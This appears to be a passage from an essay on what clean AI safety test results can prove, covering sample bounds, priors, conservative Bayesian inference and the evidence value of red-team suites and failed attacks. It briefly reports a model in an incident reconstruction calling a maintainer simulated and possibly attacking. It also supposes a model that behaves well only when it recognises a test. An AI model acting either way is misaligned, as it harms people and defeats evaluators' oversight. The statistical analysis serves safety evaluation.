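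A shared cause can make the assumption false even if the average success rates are correct. Suppose that in 8.8% of attempts at the whole task, the agent has a tool that gets it past every milestone, and otherwise it always fails. A tester who starts each run afresh will measure an 8.8% success rate at every milestone. Multiplying the four rates gives a probability of one in 16,600 for the whole task, but the agent passes all four milestones on the first try 8.8% of the time. The 40 failures then provide no more evidence than 40 clean samples of a single behaviour.

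The agent may also learn from its failures, or reach states that differ from the ones the tester prepared. In UK AISI's reconstruction of its incident, for example, the automatic summary of Mythos 5's earlier work referred to real people with words such as "persona", and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral wording before restarting the model. This made the summary accurate, but it also removed a mistake the model had made on its own, which may have made an attack more likely. They also found that Mythos 5 more often called the maintainer simulated as the task went on, so its chance of attacking may have depended on how long it had been working. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues in which estimates built from milestones could understate how often agents completed whole tasks.

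## What should one believe after a clean test?

After 299 clean samples, a tester can state with 95% confidence that a named behaviour has a probability below 1%. The 95% is the method's success rate over many tests. It is not the chance that this behaviour's probability is below 1%, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

Suppose a tester draws 299 samples from each of 1,000 models. In 990 of them the behaviour has a probability of 1%, and in the other ten it never occurs. About 49 of the 990 have a clean test by luck, and so do all ten of the others. The method is wrong about fewer than 5% of the models, as intended. Yet 83% of the models with clean tests have the 1% rate. If instead ten models had the 1% rate and the behaviour never occurred in the other 990, a model with a clean test would have a one in 2,000 chance of having the 1% rate.

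*From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) makes the same point about inductive reasoning in general. To decide what to believe about a particular model, the tester needs a prior, a measure of how plausible each value of p was before the test.

### Updating a prior

Bayes's rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior plausibility of each value of p by the chance that this value would produce the data, then rescaling the results to add up to one. For a clean sample of size n, the multiplier is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to one for tiny values of p and close to zero for large ones.

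The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of p between zero and one equally plausible. After n clean samples, the probability that p is above some value u is then (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

This is the classical bound for a sample with one more response in it. With a uniform prior, 298 clean samples therefore justify a 95% probability that p is below 1%. People easily confuse the two statements because the numbers agree so closely, but the agreement depends on the prior. A uniform prior is a strange opinion to hold about dangerous behaviour, because before any testing it gives a 99% chance that the model shows the behaviour in more than 1% of responses, and a 50% chance that it does so in more than half.

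The same prior gives a probability for the next response. Averaging p over the posterior gives

P(next response shows the behaviour) = 1 / (n + 2)

Pierre-Simon Laplace used the rule of succession to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. By this rule, after 10,000 sunrises and no failures, the chance of a failure the next day is about one in 10,000.

A developer usually cares about more than one future response. Under a uniform prior, the chance that N responses are all clean is 1/(N + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m clean responses by the chance of n clean responses gives

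P(next m responses are clean) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m is n + 1, this probability is exactly one half. After 10,000 clean samples, there is only an even chance that the next 10,001 responses will all be clean. Littlewood and Strigini found the same result for programs that had run without failure. The developer could be 95% sure only that the next 526 responses would all be clean. The chance that the next million would all be clean is about 1%.

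### How much the prior matters

Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior for someone who knows nothing, with a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It gives more weight to values near zero and near one. After a clean sample of n responses, the 95% upper limit is about 1.92/n instead of 3/n, and there is an even chance that the next 3n responses will all be clean.

For a rare behaviour, a tester might instead treat each tenfold range of p between one in 100 million and 1 as equally plausible. Jeffreys also suggested a prior for testing universal laws, which here would assign a probability of one half to p being exactly zero and spread the other half uniformly. The table shows what each prior implies after the same 10,000 clean samples.

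| Prior | 95% upper limit on p | Chance that the next response shows the behaviour | Chance that the next 10,000 are clean | Chance that the next million are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.00030 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 0.00019 | 1 in 20,000 | 71% | 10% |
| Equal weight for each power of ten | 0.00006 | 1 in 86,000 | 92% | 47% |
| Half at zero, half uniform | 0 | 1 in 100 million | 99.995% | 99.99% |

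The three priors without a lump at zero give upper limits within a factor of five of one another. The last column ranges from 1% to 99.99%, so the answer for a million uses depends almost entirely on the prior.

The last row differs so much because only the mixed prior allows for the behaviour being impossible. Under the other three priors, the probability that p is exactly zero starts at zero, and clean samples cannot raise it. Under the mixed prior, n clean samples multiply the odds that p is zero by n + 1, so even odds become a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the prior probability were one in a million, 10,000 clean samples would raise it to only about 1%. Costa objects that Jeffreys's remedy fixes the arithmetic by assuming part of the conclusion.

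A language model without truncation gives every possible response a positive probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. But putting some prior belief on p being below one in a trillion has the same effect as putting it on zero, because no feasible test could tell the two apart. The tester therefore only has to find it plausible that the behaviour is too rare to matter.

The factor of n + 1 is also misleadingly large. It comes from comparing p = 0 with a uniform prior, under which the behaviour would almost certainly have appeared within the first few hundred samples. If we instead compare p = 0 with the prior that weights each power of ten equally, 10,000 clean samples multiply the odds that p = 0 by 2.1, not 10,001. Someone who started out 50% confident that p = 0 should move to 68%.

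Priors can also cause trouble when a test has many prompts. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own prior and update it after each response. For a set of 100 harmful requests, they found a 90% probability that GPT-4o-mini refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Their method uses the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next. Classical bounds would need a correction for this, but Bayesian updating does not, because it depends on the responses and not on the plan for collecting them.

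Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent, so a clean result on one doesn't change the estimates for the others. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a uniform prior on its rate of bad responses and gets five clean responses. The posterior mean rate for each prompt is then one in seven, and there is an even chance that the worst prompt has a rate above 56%. Few testers would believe that after seeing 500 responses with none bad. Kher and colleagues suggest linking the prompts in future work, so that evidence about one would count for the rest.

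### Taking the worst prior that fits

Engineers who assess safety software have the same difficulty. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software protecting Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that if we are fairly confident of the stronger figure, we can treat the weaker one as certain, and they work out when this is justified.

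In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 99% sure that p is below 0.0005", rather than specifying a full prior. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts 99% of the probability at p = 0.0005 and the other 1% at p = 1, where the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1.05%. Assuming the worst prior is so pessimistic that an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that p was below one in 10,000 to claim a failure chance of one in 1,000 without testing.

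A single clean demand rules out p = 1, so the worst prior now has its 1% at a value of p that could have survived the test. After 50 clean demands, that value is about 0.02, because a higher p would probably have caused a failure already and a lower p would add less to the chance of a future one. The chance of failure on the next demand is now at most 0.057%, and after 1,000 clean demands it is at most 0.0504%. This bound never falls below 0.05%, however long the test, because the expert didn't say how far below 0.0005 p might be.

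The expert can get past this limit by giving some probability to p = 0. If the expert assigns 90 of the 99 percentage points to p = 0, 1,000 clean demands reduce the chance of failure to 0.0032%. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple system might be perfect than judging how likely an imperfect one is to have some tiny failure rate.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, start from that judgement alone. If the prior probability of p = 0 is P, and n trials have been clean, the chance that the next n will also be clean is at least

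2√P / (1 + √P)

With P at one half, this is 83%. The mixed prior in the table above also put one half at zero, but gave 99.995% after 10,000 clean samples. The difference comes entirely from where each prior puts the other half. The worst prior puts it all at a rate of about one in 11,000, and a behaviour that rare would go unseen in 10,000 samples 41% of the time.

The formula does not contain n, so a longer test does not raise the guarantee for an equally long future. It does lengthen the future that the guarantee covers. To be 95% sure of further clean use, the assessor needs the following prior belief:

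| Length of further clean use | Prior probability of p = 0 needed |
|---|---|
| 4% of the test | 7% |
| A fifth of the test | 50% |
| As long as the test | 82% |
| 5 times the test | 92% |
| 100 times the test | 95% |

In the last row, the test has added almost nothing. The first rows are more useful because they allow a cautious release in stages, with each clean stage justifying a longer one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini designed the method for self-driving vehicles. They do not expect anyone to believe that a car on public roads is perfect, so they instead assume, for example, 80% confidence that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. That rate gives only about a 1% chance of an accident over the first million kilometres, so treating it as zero does little harm. A language model's developer would need a similar assumption, and could rely on it only for a limited number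 of uses.

This caution greatly increases the number of clean tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean demands would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. With a full uniform prior, 4,602 are enough. They then keep only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges, and assume the worst prior that fits those probabilities. The number needed rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. In the most demanding of these cases, the worst prior puts 99.99% of its weight near a failure probability of one in 4,200.

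Salako and Muhammad point out that a single failure can also reduce the guaranteed chance of any clean future to zero, no matter how many successes came before or after. The failure proves that p is not zero, so if the assessor has stated only a belief in p = 0, the worst prior can put all its remaining weight close to p = 1.

Engineers are still developing these methods for self-driving vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that reuse evidence from before a software change, assuming the change was an improvement.

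### Separating the evidence from the prior

Two people with different priors can still agree on how strongly a test result should move them. Suppose the question is whether p has a higher value, p₁, or a lower one, p₀. Bayes's rule then takes a simple form:

odds of p₁ after the test = odds of p₁ before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if p is p₁, divided by its chance if p is p₀. For n clean samples, those chances are (1 − p₁)ⁿ and (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so the ratio is

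[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

For small probabilities, this ratio is about e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)). In the opening example, p₁ was 1% and p₀ was zero, so 299 clean samples gave a ratio of 0.05. That reduced odds of 99 to 1 to 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this ratio to tests in which people try to provoke harmful responses. AdvBench, a widely used set of such prompts, has 520. A clean result on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.001 as if it is 0.0005, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. At ten times those rates, 0.01 against 0.005, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

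The ratio is close to one in the first case partly because it is hard to distinguish a rate from half that rate. Kaur makes this comparison because developers often claim to have halved a rate. If the comparison were between a rate of 0.001 and a rate of zero, the ratio for 520 clean responses would be 0.59.

The ratio needed for release depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer who starts from even odds should release only if the ratio is 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when distinguishing a rate of 1% from half that rate, 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%, and about 92,000 for 0.01%.

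#### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur compared eight published sets of test prompts with these requirements. Recalculating the figures for the five that the paper names gives:

| Test suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result if the rate is 1% | Chance of a clean result if the rate is 0.1% | How strongly a clean result favours 0.05% over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 1.13 to 1 |
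| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 1.17 to 1 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 1.22 to 1 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 1.30 to 1 |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | below 0.0001% | 12% | 2.9 to 1 |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses, but none has the 2,995 needed if it occurs in 0.1%. Telling two models apart takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%. The chance is 23% with AdvBench and 59% with SafetyBench.

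The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the harm rates, so it doesn't measure the quality of the prompts. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

Readers often lack the figures to do this calculation. In nine safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials. It was for Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But the developers had sampled five responses per prompt, so the rate per response is still unknown.

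Kaur also argues that no feasible set of prompts can give useful evidence about the rarest harms. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a rate below about one in 72,000. The arithmetic is right, but the limit of 100,000 is an assumption. Angell and colleagues drew more than 15 million responses in one study. The argument also covers only independent draws from the model itself. Importance sampling can do better where it works, though it may miss whole kinds of failure.

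#### A clean result against one failure

People tend to treat a single failure as more informative than any number of clean responses. Kaur shows that this is not always so. One failure in n samples has a likelihood ratio of

(p₁ / p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one failure moves the odds by a factor of 1.54 towards the higher rate. A clean result would have moved them by a factor of 1.30 towards the lower rate, so the failure is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Kaur concludes that the clean result is stronger above that rate, and at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale.

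The figures are correct, but at 1% a clean result and a single failure both favour the lower rate. In 520 prompts, a rate of 1% should produce about five failures, and a rate of 0.5% between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favours the lower one by about 7 to 1. Kaur notes that a single failure can switch from favouring the higher rate to favouring the lower, which happens when the higher rate passes about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

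#### What a failed attack proves

The same ratio applies to a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers, if each whole attack counts as one trial. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 9 to 1 in favour of safety. It would take about 4,400 clean responses to AdvBench-style prompts to favour a rate of 0.0005 over a rate of 0.001 as strongly.

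Now suppose another attack also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of safe ones too. A failure is then only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Even five independent failures give a ratio of only 7.6 to 1, which is weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first attack. On a logarithmic scale, each failure of the first attack carries about five times as much evidence as a failure of the second, not the two orders of magnitude stated in one caption in Kaur's paper. If an attack succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would be no evidence either way. The usual measure is the attack success rate, but both attacks have the same rate against unsafe models, so it cannot show which is the better test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons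 of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A tester needs a model known to be unsafe in the relevant way to measure how often an attack succeeds against unsafe models, and a model known to be safe to measure the rate for safe models. Kaur reports that developers often build unsafe reference models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against those models.

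### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

*Limitations*, the last section of an online chapter on AI evaluations, contrasts absence of evidence with evidence of absence. It says that a test can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. This is correct as a claim about proof. The popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is a stronger claim, and it is usually false if taken literally.

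If seeing a behaviour would make us more confident that the model is prone to it, then testing for it and not seeing it must make us less confident. Otherwise we could predict, before running the test, that our confidence would rise on average. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result should change our confidence. For 300 clean samples, the ratio between a rate of 1% and a rate of zero is 0.049, which is strong evidence against the 1% rate. The ratio between a rate of one in a million and a rate of zero is 0.9997, so the same result is almost no evidence against a rate that low. A clean result is also no evidence if the detector cannot recognise the behaviour, because the result would then be clean whatever the rate.

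A clean result can even count against a model. Suppose a tester is 99% sure that a model misbehaves in one response in 1,000, both in tests and in use. The tester assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the model recognises tests, behaves perfectly in them and misbehaves far more often in use. A model that doesn't recognise tests would have a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean samples, while one that does would be certain to produce them. After seeing 3,000 clean samples, the tester should therefore raise the probability that the model recognises tests from 1% to 17%.
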